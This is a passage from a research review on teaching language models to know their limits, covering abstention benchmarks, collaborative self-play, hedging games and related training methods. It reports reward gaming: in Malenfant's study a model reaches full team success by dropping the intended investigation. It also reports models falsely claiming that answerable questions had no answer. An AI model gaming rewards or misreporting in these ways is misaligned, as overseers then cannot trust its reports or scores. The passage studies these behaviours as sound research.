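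Hathidara therefore measured discrimination in two ways, using the first three steps of each attempt. The AUROC for telling tasks apart rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one of the four reward versions showed a clear gain. The AUROC for telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change. The agent had learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail, but had not reliably improved at recognizing when an attempt was going wrong. In a set of text adventure games, a trained agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones during the opening steps. That skill matters most to someone deciding whether to interrupt an agent, because a person can often judge a task's difficulty before the agent starts.

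### When "unknown" is one of the choices

Models can also abstain for reasons that have little to do with what they know. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on logic questions whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option led the models to choose it 34.5% of the time and lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano was the most affected, choosing "Unknown" on 69% of the questions in one set. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect.

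The models chose the extra option nearly as often when it was an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. How often a model chooses an "unknown" option therefore depends on the format of the question as well as on the model.

Without the option to decline, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had previously declined. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these questions, but guessing alone would give 50%, and a model that could answer a third of them and guessed the rest would get about 67%. The models got 79% right across all the questions, so those they declined were harder than average, and some of the abstention was justified. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question had no answer, the models said the question had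 no answer at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had one.

Selective prediction usually applies a single confidence threshold to both cases, which makes these two reasons easy to confuse. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found, in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, that the signal separating answerable from unanswerable questions differs from the one separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that has learned to spot missing premises may therefore be no better at recognizing that it doesn't know a date.

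### How leading models do in 2026

In July 2026, before the latest generation of models came out, *AgentAbstain* tested 17 leading models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and abstain in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%, while GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models were 21 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should abstain. They were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required looking something up.

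AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, was the standard test before agents became the main concern. It combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, and is best known for finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. That finding held up in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), which compared six reasoning models with versions tuned only to follow instructions. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in the reasoning versions, which wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

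Researchers still use AbstentionBench, but a high score on it has become easier to get. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a single arithmetic problem, which asked for the price of a payphone call without giving the initial rate. The model learned to respond like a frozen copy of itself that had a two-sentence instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable, but it did not see the instruction itself. After ten updates, its score on a test that drew partly on AbstentionBench rose from 66.9% to 86.6%. It correctly abstained on 86.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The instruction alone had raised the score to 81.9% without any training, so the model could evidently already recognize a missing premise. The training improved its control over when to abstain, but probably not its monitoring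 of whether a question can be answered.

AbstentionBench also leaves out the case that matters most for self-knowledge, a question that has an answer the model being tested doesn't know. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable.

Leading models have made slower progress on that kind of ignorance than their falling error rates suggest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. On SimpleQA Verified, a newer version of SimpleQA, no leading model combines high accuracy with few errors. Most answer nearly everything and make many errors, and those that decline more questions give fewer right answers as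 well as fewer wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues estimated how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors by abstaining. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. RLCR's AUROC on unfamiliar tests was 0.68, lower than the 0.71 in the simulation.

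Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge uncertain answers than abstain, with wording that reflects how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. This would save many of the right answers that abstention discards. But because the wording reflects consistency, a model would still state errors it makes consistently with full confidence. They accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct.

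### Does every model and skill need new labels?

One argument for social training is that direct supervision is laborious. Its labels describe how one model performed on one kind of question, so researchers would need new labels whenever they changed the model or the skill.

Labels go out of date when the model changes. Yang and colleagues took the decisions of a model trained to assess Qwen3-8B and applied them to the weaker Qwen3-1.7B. The decisions overestimated the share of questions the smaller model could solve by 11 percentage points, whereas Qwen3-1.7B's own trained version was off by 0.3. Averaged over all such pairings, however, the difference was small, with an error of 7.2 points for mismatched models and 4.9 for matched ones. New labels also take little human work if the correct answers are already known, because a researcher can run the new model and mark its answers automatically.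 RLCR marks each answer as the model produces it during training, so its labels never describe an older version of the model.

Models have more trouble when the skill changes. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B either to state a numerical confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training GPT-4.1-mini on numerical confidence raised its AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects, with no change in accuracy. The gain was 0.05 on three untrained subjects (medicine, law and common misconceptions), and its calibration on common misconceptions got worse.

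Training a model either to state its confidence or to compare questions did not reliably improve it at the other task, although both seem to require the same information. If the model could consult a general sense of its own certainty, training on one task should have improved both. Training on the two tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini a further gain of 0.03 in AUROC on the new subjects. Llama gained a similar amount in stating confidence but became worse at comparing questions. Because skills might not transfer between tasks, a model trained in a team might learn when to hedge to a partner without getting better at stating a probability to a user.

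Some of the benefit doesn't require correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues made their training labels by sampling ten answers to each question, measuring the share that agreed with the most common one, and using an answer key to convert that share into a realistic probability. When they skipped the conversion, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, but its calibration error on familiar subjects rose from about 0.05 to about 0.3. The model could therefore learn which answers deserved more confidence from the agreement among its own answers, but it relied on the answer key to learn how much confidence to state.

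Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, went further and rewarded only a model's agreement with itself, starting from 100 human-checked examples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B invented tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that matched the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama's judgments of its own tasks matched its original classification 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. On SelfAware, a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1.

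These gains are hard to interpret as self-knowledge. A model that called every task feasible would receive the full reward, and the first test measures much the same agreement that the reward encouraged. SelfAware is a fairer test, but it concerns questions that nobody can answer. Qwen classed as infeasible the task of finding a good way to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which has more to do with propriety than ability. The reported settings also sample the eight judgments at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's outputs nearly identical, so it is unclear how much disagreement there was for the reward to reduce.

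Direct supervision does not always need fresh labels for every model and skill. Li and Gu changed when a model abstains by using only one unlabeled problem, though they had to know that it was unanswerable. The gain disappeared when they restored the rate missing from the problem. A model can also learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones by using agreement among its own answers instead of an answer key, and some of what it learns carries over to new subjects.

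When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, sampling it again doesn't expose the error. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, a model's confidence in such answers fell only when it had trained on similar questions with known answers. A second agent might expose the error, provided that it doesn't make the same one.

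## Can a shared team reward teach a model when to answer, search or hedge?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy can expose an error only if it has information the first lacks. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed collaborative self-play, which gives the copies different information by giving them different search tools. They presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and it remains the most direct test of whether a model can learn its limits from working with others.

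### One question, three agents

One agent, the asker, receives a question but has no search tool. It can ask two helpers, each of which can search a different collection of documents. A helper can search or reply straight away, and its reply can be a plain answer or a hedge. The asker uses the replies to give the team's final answer. The team's reward is the quality of that answer minus a small penalty for every search.

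Suppose the question is where a little-known composer was born. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other a collection of medical papers, and each search lowers the team's reward by 0.1. The Wikipedia helper searches, finds the town and answers without hedging. The medical helper doesn't search and gives a hedged guess. The asker chooses the unhedged answer, which is correct, so the team's reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

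If the medical helper had also searched, the team would have earned only 0.8. If it had stated its wrong guess plainly, the asker would have had two confident answers and no way to choose between them, and picking one at random would have earned 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. Hedging instead of stating the guess plainly therefore earned the team 0.5 more on average, although nobody marked the hedge as correct.

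On an easier question, such as the capital of France, both helpers could have answered from memory and earned the full 1.0. To do well across many questions, a helper has to judge whether it already knows the answer, whether its tool is likely to find it, and whether it can trust the text the tool returns.

All three agents run on the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, and differ only in their instructions and tools. What one role learns is therefore available to the others, and to the model when it later works alone. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) have since used one set of weights and a collective reward to train teams of up to nine agents with a much larger model, though they trained them for long tasks rather than self-knowledge.

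### Choosing which exchanges to copy

In each round of training, the model works through each question many times, the researchers score the results, and the model learns to imitate the good ones. The difficulty is that a bad decision sometimes leads to a good result.

Suppose the team tries a question twenty times. In ten attempts, neither helper searches, and three of their guesses are right. In the other ten, one helper searches while the other hedges, and eight of the final answers are right. A correct guess earns a reward of 1.0, while a successful search earns only 0.9, so a method that copied the single highest-reward attempt would teach the model to guess.

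Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compare sequences of actions, not single attempts. They group the attempts by who searched, answered or hedged, and choose the sequence with the highest average reward:

s* = argmax over s of the mean of r(ρ), for all attempts ρ that followed s

In the example, guessing averages 0.3 and searching averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so searching has the higher average. The researchers then train the model on the best attempt that followed the sequence with the highest average. If the model could already answer the question from memory 95% of the time, and searching raised this to 98%, guessing would average 0.95 and searching 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, so the model would learn not to search.

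This brings the method closer to direct supervision than the word "social" suggests, because the averages reflect how often this particular model gets each question right, as Yang and colleagues' "self-solve" and "delegate" labels did. But the researchers still don't specify when a helper should hedge. The comparison determines what hedging suits the reward.

### Why one helper should hedge

Eisenstein and colleagues analyze a game between two players with different tools to explain why a shared reward should produce honest hedging. In a simple version, each player either searches and answers plainly, or skips the search and offers a hedged guess. If only one player answers plainly, the team uses that answer. Otherwise, it picks one of the two answers at random. After a search, Player 1 is right with probability p₁ and Player 2 with a lower probability p₂. A guess is right with probability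 g. Each player's reward is the team's accuracy, minus δ if that player searched.

| | Player 2 searches | Player 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 searches | Both get (p₁ + p₂)/2 − δ | Player 1 gets p₁ − δ, Player 2 gets p₁ |
| Player 1 hedges | Player 1 gets p₂, Player 2 gets p₂ − δ | Both get g |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. Eisenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about when the game has just one equilibrium, with the better-equipped player searching and the other hedging. For the payoffs above, the proof is short. If Player 2 hedges, Player 1 gains by searching as long as p₁ − δ > g. If Player 2 searches, Player 1 still gains by searching as long as (p₁ + p₂)/2 − δ > p₂, which simplifies to

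p₁ − p₂ > 2δ

When both conditions hold, Player 1 should search whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 should then hedge, because searching would incur a penalty of δ and replace some of Player 1's answers with worse ones.

The next table gives the payoffs for two pairs of tools, with a guessing accuracy of 0.3 and a search cost of 0.1. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

| Who searches | Search accuracies 0.8 and 0.35 | Search accuracies 0.6 and 0.55 |
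|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.475, 0.475 | 0.475, 0.475 |
| Only Player 1 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Only Player 2 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.35, the only equilibrium has Player 1 search and Player 2 hedge. Player 2 wouldn't gain by searching even if Player 1 didn't, because searching raises its accuracy only from 30% to 35% and takes 0.1 off its payoff. If Player 2 instead stated its guess without hedging, the team would choose at random between Player 1's answer, which is right 80% of the time, and Player 2's, which is right 30% of the time. Because Player 2 shares the team's reward, its payoff would fall from 0.80 to 0.55.

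With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.55, there are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. Player 1 can search while Player 2 hedges, or the reverse. In the second case the player who is likelier to be right after a search is the one who hedges, and it has no reason to change, because searching would lower its payoff from 0.55 to 0.475. Someone who saw only the hedge could not tell which player had the better tool. (The players can also randomize. In that equilibrium the weaker player searches about 73% of the time and the stronger one about 55%, so the hedges would be slightly misleading.)

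In the experiment, every search reduces the whole team's reward, whereas in the game it reduces only the searching player's. This doesn't change the equilibria, because a player's own choice doesn't affect the deduction for the other's search. But sharing the deductions makes both players prefer the equilibrium in which Player 1 searches, since the team earns 0.50 there and 0.45 when Player 2 searches.

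The training method should in principle find the better of the two, since it picks the sequence with the highest average reward, but the gap is small compared with the noise. The team would need about 780 attempts at a question each way before a difference of 0.05 reached two standard errors. With nearly equal tools, which helper learned to hedge would often depend on chance.

### What a hedge means in a team

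The same reasoning can be extended to a helper that has already formed an answer and is deciding how to present it. Let p be its chance of being right, m its partner's average chance on the same question, and w the probability that the asker prefers a plain answer to a hedged one. If the asker otherwise chooses at random, then answering plainly instead of hedging changes the team's expected accuracy by

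(w − ½)(p − m)

A helper should therefore answer plainly when it is likelier to be right than its partner. A helper that is 85% sure should hedge if its partner is right 90% of the time, while one that is 20% sure should answer plainly if its partner is right 10% of the time. A user, however, wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The proportion of answers that a model hedges after team training will depend on how accurate its partners were. For solo use, discrimination (how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones) matters more than this proportion, because a developer can adjust the cut-off for hedging afterwards.

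When both helpers are equally ignorant, p and m are equal, and hedging doesn't change the expected reward. So the team reward does little to teach the model to admit ignorance that all its copies share. Because the helpers have identical weights, most differences between them must come from their tools, so the training probably teaches a model more about when its search has failed than about gaps in its memory. It could still help with those gaps, because a helper that learns to hedge when the retrieved text never mentions the composer may also hedge when its partner would have found nothing either.

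The formula also shows that the reward alone does not determine what a hedge means, because that depends on how the asker treats hedged answers. If the asker ignored hedges (w = 0.5), a hedge would never affect the result, so training could not reward it. If the asker preferred hedged answers (w below 0.5), the team would do best if helpers hedged when they were *more* likely to be right.

The base model already heeded hedges in 80% of the cases where it mattered, so Eisenstein and colleagues did not have to solve this problem. With w = 0.8, the incentive to hedge honestly is 60% as strong as with an asker that always heeds hedges. The model had presumably learned what "I'm not sure" means from human writing. Self-play could then teach it when to use the phrase, but the experiment does not show that agents could develop such a convention by themselves. Earlier attempts give some reason to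 doubt that they could. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites agents that invented uninterpretable ways of communicating during self-play, and others that started with ordinary language but drifted away from it.

### The model on its own

Eisenstein and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and then gave it questions and a search tool but no one to ask. They compared it with the original model, with instructions on when to search and hedge, and with a version that had learned alone by action supervision, which is direct training on labels.

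The self-play model searched far less often than the prompted one. To tell whether it knew its limits, we need to know which searches it dropped, because any model penalized for searching will learn to search less. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and searching finds the answers to 60% of the rest. It gets 40 + 36 = 76 right if it searches only for the 60 answers it doesn't know, but about 62 if it picks 60 questions to search at random, even if searching never makes it miss a question it knew.

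The researchers therefore also measured answer quality on four datasets using F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in the correct one and runs from 0 to 1. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and other named things, the self-play model scored 0.434 with Wikipedia search, about 16% higher than the 0.373 for action supervision.

This is a good result for self-play, but F1 measures answer quality, not self-knowledge. The self-play model learned from complete successful exchanges, so it may have become better at deciding when to search, but also at writing search queries or picking the answer out of a document. One could separate these effects by forcing both models to search on every question and seeing how much of the gap remained.

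The confidence results bear more directly on self-knowledge. A model trained by self-play, with no labels for hedging, ranked its answers by confidence almost as well as one trained with action supervision, which provided those labels throughout. This is the clearest case so far of solo transfer in a language model. Unlike the arithmetic tests that followed Okita's experiments with children, the evaluation measured confidence as well as correct answers.

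Self-play's advantage is that one reward taught both searching and hedging. The direct method did slightly better at ranking answers by confidence, so the result is not evidence that interaction can teach a model more about its limits than direct supervision can.

### Hiding who the helpers are

In the main experiment, the asker did not know which helper had which tool. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a version in which the asker knew this, and the resulting model's confidence in its answers was less well calibrated.

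The two-player game suggests why. Suppose that on a question about a composer, the helper with the Wikipedia tool finds the answer 80% of the time, and the other helper's guess is right 30% of the time. An asker that knows which helper has the tool can rely on that helper and ignore the other, so the team gets 80% of such questions right whether the other helper hedges or bluffs. When the asker doesn't know, a bluff leaves it choosing between the two answers at random, which lowers the team's accuracy to 55%. Hiding the helpers' identities therefore makes the reward depend on how honestly they describe their confidence.

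Knowing whom to trust helps the asker, as it helps preschoolers, but it seems to have weakened the helpers' training in this experiment. Many practical systems give each agent a visible specialty, such as "medical researcher" or "programmer", so teams designed to perform well may be poor settings for agents to learn their own limits.

Even when an asker knows a helper's specialty, it could still need the helper's hedges, because even the Wikipedia tool fails on some questions about composers. This may be why revealing the identities weakened calibration but did not eliminate it. The comparison used one team design and one base model, so it is better evidence that the information available to each agent matters than of how large the effect will be with other teams or models.

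### Team success without the intended skill

A team can also earn its reward in a way that depends little on what each agent knows. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game that makes this easy to detect. Each of two agents must choose among options with visible values, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it must accept a penalty and give up a small reward of its own to do so. It can then post a warning. Both agents are meant to succeed by investigating, warning each other and heeding the warnings.

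Malenfant let a model called Muse Spark 1.1 rewrite its own instructions in response to its scores. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents investigated fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always had the highest visible value, and the model had learned to avoid the highest-valued option without asking anyone. When Malenfant kept the new instructions but changed which option was unsafe, success fell to 12.5% under one arrangement and to zero under another.

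Malenfant deliberately built the regularity into the game, and the model's instructions changed, not its weights. Still, questions have similar regularities. A helper might learn that questions about diseases suit one tool and questions about composers the other, and hedge according to the topic. It would do well in the team, and on similar questions when working alone, without monitoring anything about its own answer. Some of this is legitimate self-knowledge, since knowing what one's tool covers is part of knowing one's limits. But hedging by topic would not help the model tell which of its answers about composers are wrong.

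Testing on new datasets makes such shortcuts less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. A stronger test would copy Malenfant's method by removing a random half of the documents from the Wikipedia collection after training. A model that hedges by topic would still answer questions about composers without hedging, while one that monitors its search results would hedge when the relevant page was missing.

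Malenfant also proposes a remedy called CREDIT, which rewards an investigation for what it contributed. It creates pairs of cases that look identical but differ in hidden facts, then replays each case with and without the investigation. A rule that relies only on appearances must fail in one case of each pair. With CREDIT, the agents kept investigating, and Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the whole intended sequence almost perfectly, whichever option was unsafe.

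Researchers could apply the same idea to collaborative self-play by replaying an exchange with a plain answer in place of a helper's hedge, then crediting the hedge with any difference in the team's reward. The method currently compares whole sequences of actions, so a pointless hedge can enter the training data because it happened alongside a good search. Replaying would remove that noise, but it would also move the method closer to direct supervision by assigning credit to a single agent's hedge.

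Malenfant's study also examines moral hazard in teams, the economic problem that arises when effort benefits everyone but one member bears its cost. That member does better by not making the effort if its share of the team's reward is too small. In Malenfant's two-agent game, the break-even share is 0.35 + k, where k is the cost of investigating, so at a cost of 0.1 an agent needs 45% of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between investigating and not investigating close to the predicted share across nine costs. Claude Fable 5 did not switch, and investigated in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it could work out the payoffs perfectly.

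Eisenstein and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving the whole team one reward. But Fable 5's behavior shows that a model starts with habits from its earlier training, just as Gemma already tended to heed hedges. A researcher who sees good teamwork after self-play has to check how much of it was there beforehand.

### Follow-ups and neighboring experiments

There does not seem to be an independent replication of collaborative self-play yet. The closest follow-up comes from several of the same researchers. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used the same way of choosing action sequences to teach an assistant what to do with an ambiguous question. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, it could guess whether the user meant the men's or the women's team, answer for both, or ask.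 The reward was

R = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant saw the costs α and β in its instructions, and the researchers varied them during training.

The trained assistant, again Gemma 2 9B, asked for clarification on 40% of the ambiguous questions in one dataset and 26% of the unambiguous ones. In a second dataset, of questions about financial documents, it asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the unambiguous ones. Its answers to the ambiguous financial questions had an average F1 of 65.7 out of 100. The untrained model scored 62.7 when it had to ask every time and 52.3 when it had to answer directly. The researchers also report results for two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, so the selection method does not depend on one model.

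In the first dataset, the assistant also asked for clarification less often when questions carried a penalty: 55% of the time with no penalty and 18% when each question lost 20 points. It adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. The same approach might stop a model's threshold for hedging from depending on the team it trained with. If a model could learn to hedge according to a stated penalty for being wrong, a user could set that threshold.

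The assistant was better at asking for clarification less often overall than at choosing which clarifying questions to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising the cost from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked for clarification. In the first dataset, it made the right change in 45% of these cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. The figures were somewhat higher for the financial questions, at 62% and 58%.

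The follow-up is indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because an ambiguous question leaves the assistant unsure what the user means rather than whether it knows the answer. The interaction was also more limited than in the original experiment, because only the assistant learned, while its partner was a fixed model that played the user and followed a set order of actions.

Liao and colleagues' experiment, which predates collaborative self-play, shows that a team reward can greatly improve a model's scores without improving its judgment. They had two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls, and trained the model on the conversations that scored above average. When the copies shared a reward, their average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1, where the highest possible average was 15. The model's average score with human players also rose, from 4.6 to 11.6.

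Much of this came from learning to play the game at all. Before training, the two copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and in the cooperative version 22% of games ended early because of repeated errors. After training, they agreed in 91% of cooperative games. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that the model had learned high-level strategy. Scores with human players began to fall before the tenth and last round of training, which suggests that copies can adapt too closely to each other. Any self-play experiment on hedging needs to rule out the same explanations, and testing the model alone does so only if the test measures confidence separately from accuracy.

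### Longer conversations and finer signals

In collaborative self-play, the agents exchange only a few short messages about questions with short factual answers. People learn about the gaps in their knowledge partly through longer conversations, when someone asks a follow-up question or points out a contradiction. It is not clear that current models could use longer conversations in this way.

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with games in which two players hold different information. In one, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and together they must work out which came earlier. The study fixed the total number of words the players could exchange and varied the number of turns. More turns should never hurt, because the players could split a long message into pieces. Yet in most cases the models did no better with more turns, and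 in games about choosing the right picture they did worse. They often stopped before using all their turns instead of checking their conclusions.

In the chess game, the strongest models accepted wrong suggestions much less often than right ones, so they were not simply agreeing with each other. People who played a similar picture game, with somewhat different rules, succeeded 86 to 91% of the time using short, informal messages. The models had not been through team training, so these results don't show that such training would fail in longer conversations. A shared reward would therefore have to teach conversation as well as self-monitoring, and a team that failed could have lacked either skill.

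A hedge is also a crude signal. If one helper is 80% sure and the other 60% sure, both may answer plainly, and an asker that picks at random will be right 70% of the time, as Anna and Ben were when they settled disagreements by tossing a coin. If the helpers stated their probabilities, the asker could choose the first. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that agents can do better by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging only proposed actions. But the advantage depends on calibration. If the second helper states 90% instead of 60%, the asker will choose it and be right only 60% of the time, worse than picking at random.

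A team reward could in principle also teach calibrated probabilities, but only as precisely as the asker's choices required. If both helpers overstated their confidence in the same way, the asker would still choose the better one and the team would lose nothing. The reward therefore favors confidence that distinguishes the better helper over confidence that is calibrated. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring every agent's stated probability against whether its answer was right, which is direct supervision inside a team.

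### Removing the answer key

A stricter test would not use the answer key. The team could instead earn its reward when the helpers agree, but copies that share a mistake would then learn to be confident about it. Giving the helpers different search tools would expose some shared mistakes, but only those that the documents contradict.

In some tasks, the environment reveals whether the team succeeded, so the team could learn from the result even if no researcher knew the solution in advance. A program passes or fails its tests, and a team that books a journey finds out whether the connections work. Eisenstein and colleagues' short questions don't provide this feedback, though they made it easy to measure whether the model was right.

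The researchers also did not test whether the model's behavior holds up after it learns new facts or gets a better search tool. A model that has learned to consult its own uncertainty should adapt better to such changes than one that has memorized which topics to hedge on. To test this, researchers could teach the same new facts to a model trained by self-play and one trained by action supervision, without any examples of hedging, and replace both models' search tools. They could then test each model alone, without further training, to see whether its confidence had adjusted to its new knowledge and search tool.

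## Does training a model as an adviser, critic or teammate improve its self-knowledge?

Collaborative self-play gave a model both teammates and a penalty for searching, and either could have taught it its limits. Researchers have also trained models in other social roles, with quite different rewards. Each experiment's value as evidence about social learning depends on what the researchers rewarded, whether they scored the model's own confidence against the right answer, and whether they tested that confidence without a partner.

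### Paying for help

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, kept the price and dropped the teammates. Their method, MASH, rewards a small model for right answers and multiplies the reward by a penalty for searching. One version of the penalty is

penalty = λ^(m − n)

where m is the number of searches in an attempt and n is the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question. With λ = 0.5, a single search halves the reward if another attempt got the question right from memory, and costs nothing if none did. A stricter version pays nothing at all for searching in the first case. Nobody labels a question as known or unknown, but the model's own successes set the price of asking for help.

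After training, Gul and colleagues took the search tool away and counted each search request as an abstention. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the strictly trained model answered 36% of the questions and got 57% of those right. A model trained without a search tool got 26% of all the questions right, so MASH had taught the model to pick out questions it was likely to answer correctly.

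They compared this with direct supervision, in which a model learned to prefer the right answer on questions it could answer and "I abstain" on the rest. The table shows how often each model declined questions that the original model always got wrong, where declining is good, and questions that the original model always got right, where declining is bad.

| Training and test questions | Always wrong: MASH | Always wrong: direct | Always right: MASH | Always right: direct |
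|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions for both | 85.4% | 84.5% | 19.3% | 12.9% |
| HotpotQA for both | 91.2% | 85.9% | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| HotpotQA, then Natural Questions | 80.0% | 77.4% | 28.3% | 9.2% |

MASH was slightly better than direct training at getting the model to decline questions it didn't know the answer to, but clearly worse at getting it to answer the ones it did know. On HotpotQA, 59.9% of the MASH model's answers were correct, compared with 53.1% of the directly trained model's. However, the MASH model answered only 29% of the questions and the directly trained model about 37%, so the two accuracy figures cover different shares of the questions.

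This transfer occurred in solo training, without any labels for the model's confidence. The model interacted only with a search engine, which has no beliefs to infer and does not react to being misled. So part of what collaborative self-play taught may have come from the penalty for searching rather than from interaction with other agents. However, collaborative self-play also taught helpers to hedge after a failed search, whereas MASH covers only the decision to ask for help.

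The quality of the help affects what the model learns. If every search halved the reward, a model with probability p of being right from memory, and s after a search, should search whenever s/2 > p. It should therefore search when its confidence is below 28% if searching succeeds 56% of the time, and below 50% if searching always succeeds. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but if the search tool were removed, it would abstain more after training with the tool that always succeeds.

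When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always supplied the correct answer, every version of the model learned to ask for help on every question within 20 training steps. Answering known questions from memory would have brought more reward, but always asking brought some reward on nearly every question and was easier to discover. They conclude that unreliable help is crucial to the method. They also suggest that rewarding abstention directly would fail in the same way, since asking a perfect helper is equivalent to abstaining for partial credit. That goes too far, because TruthRL also rewards abstention more than a wrong answer and less than a right one, and its model still answered many questions.

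Later work has moved back towards labels. *SAAS* (2026) first sorts questions by whether the model needs to search, then penalizes only unnecessary searches, which resembles training on "self-solve" and "delegate" labels. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers* (2026) provides a test of 400 multiple-choice questions drawn from news articles published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Some questions depend on the news, others are general questions that a model may already be able to answer, and all include an option to abstain. The test scores the same model with and without a search tool, as a test of solo transfer should.

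### Speaking to a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a speaker model using a listener's reactions to its answers. The speaker wrote ten responses to each of about 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew about the subject and replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, so the listener had to judge by how confident the speaker sounded.

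An answer key supplied the other half of the signal. The training ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

LACIE compared responses to the same question. If all ten were wrong, a rule that only ranked right answers above wrong ones would teach the speaker nothing, but LACIE would still train it to prefer a tentative wrong answer to a confident one.

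As a control, the researchers also trained models on correctness alone. Across three base models, LACIE raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptances by an average of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the control. With LACIE, the AUROC for the largest model, Llama3-70B, rose from 0.53 to 0.80. Although the training examples contained no abstentions, Mistral-7B went from declining under 1% of questions to declining 25%. The original model had done badly on the questions that the trained model declined. But the conversational version of Llama3-8B abstained slightly less after LACIE than after training on correctness alone.

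The training also helped people judge the model's answers. Five annotators decided whether to accept Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions they couldn't answer themselves. After the model was trained, they accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers, down from 32 of 42, and 30 of 37 right answers, down from 31 of 37. If accepting or rejecting an answer is treated as a two-level confidence rating, the AUROC rose from about 0.54 to 0.70.

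On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the control. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%, so replacing answers with "I don't know" could explain at most about a third of the gain.

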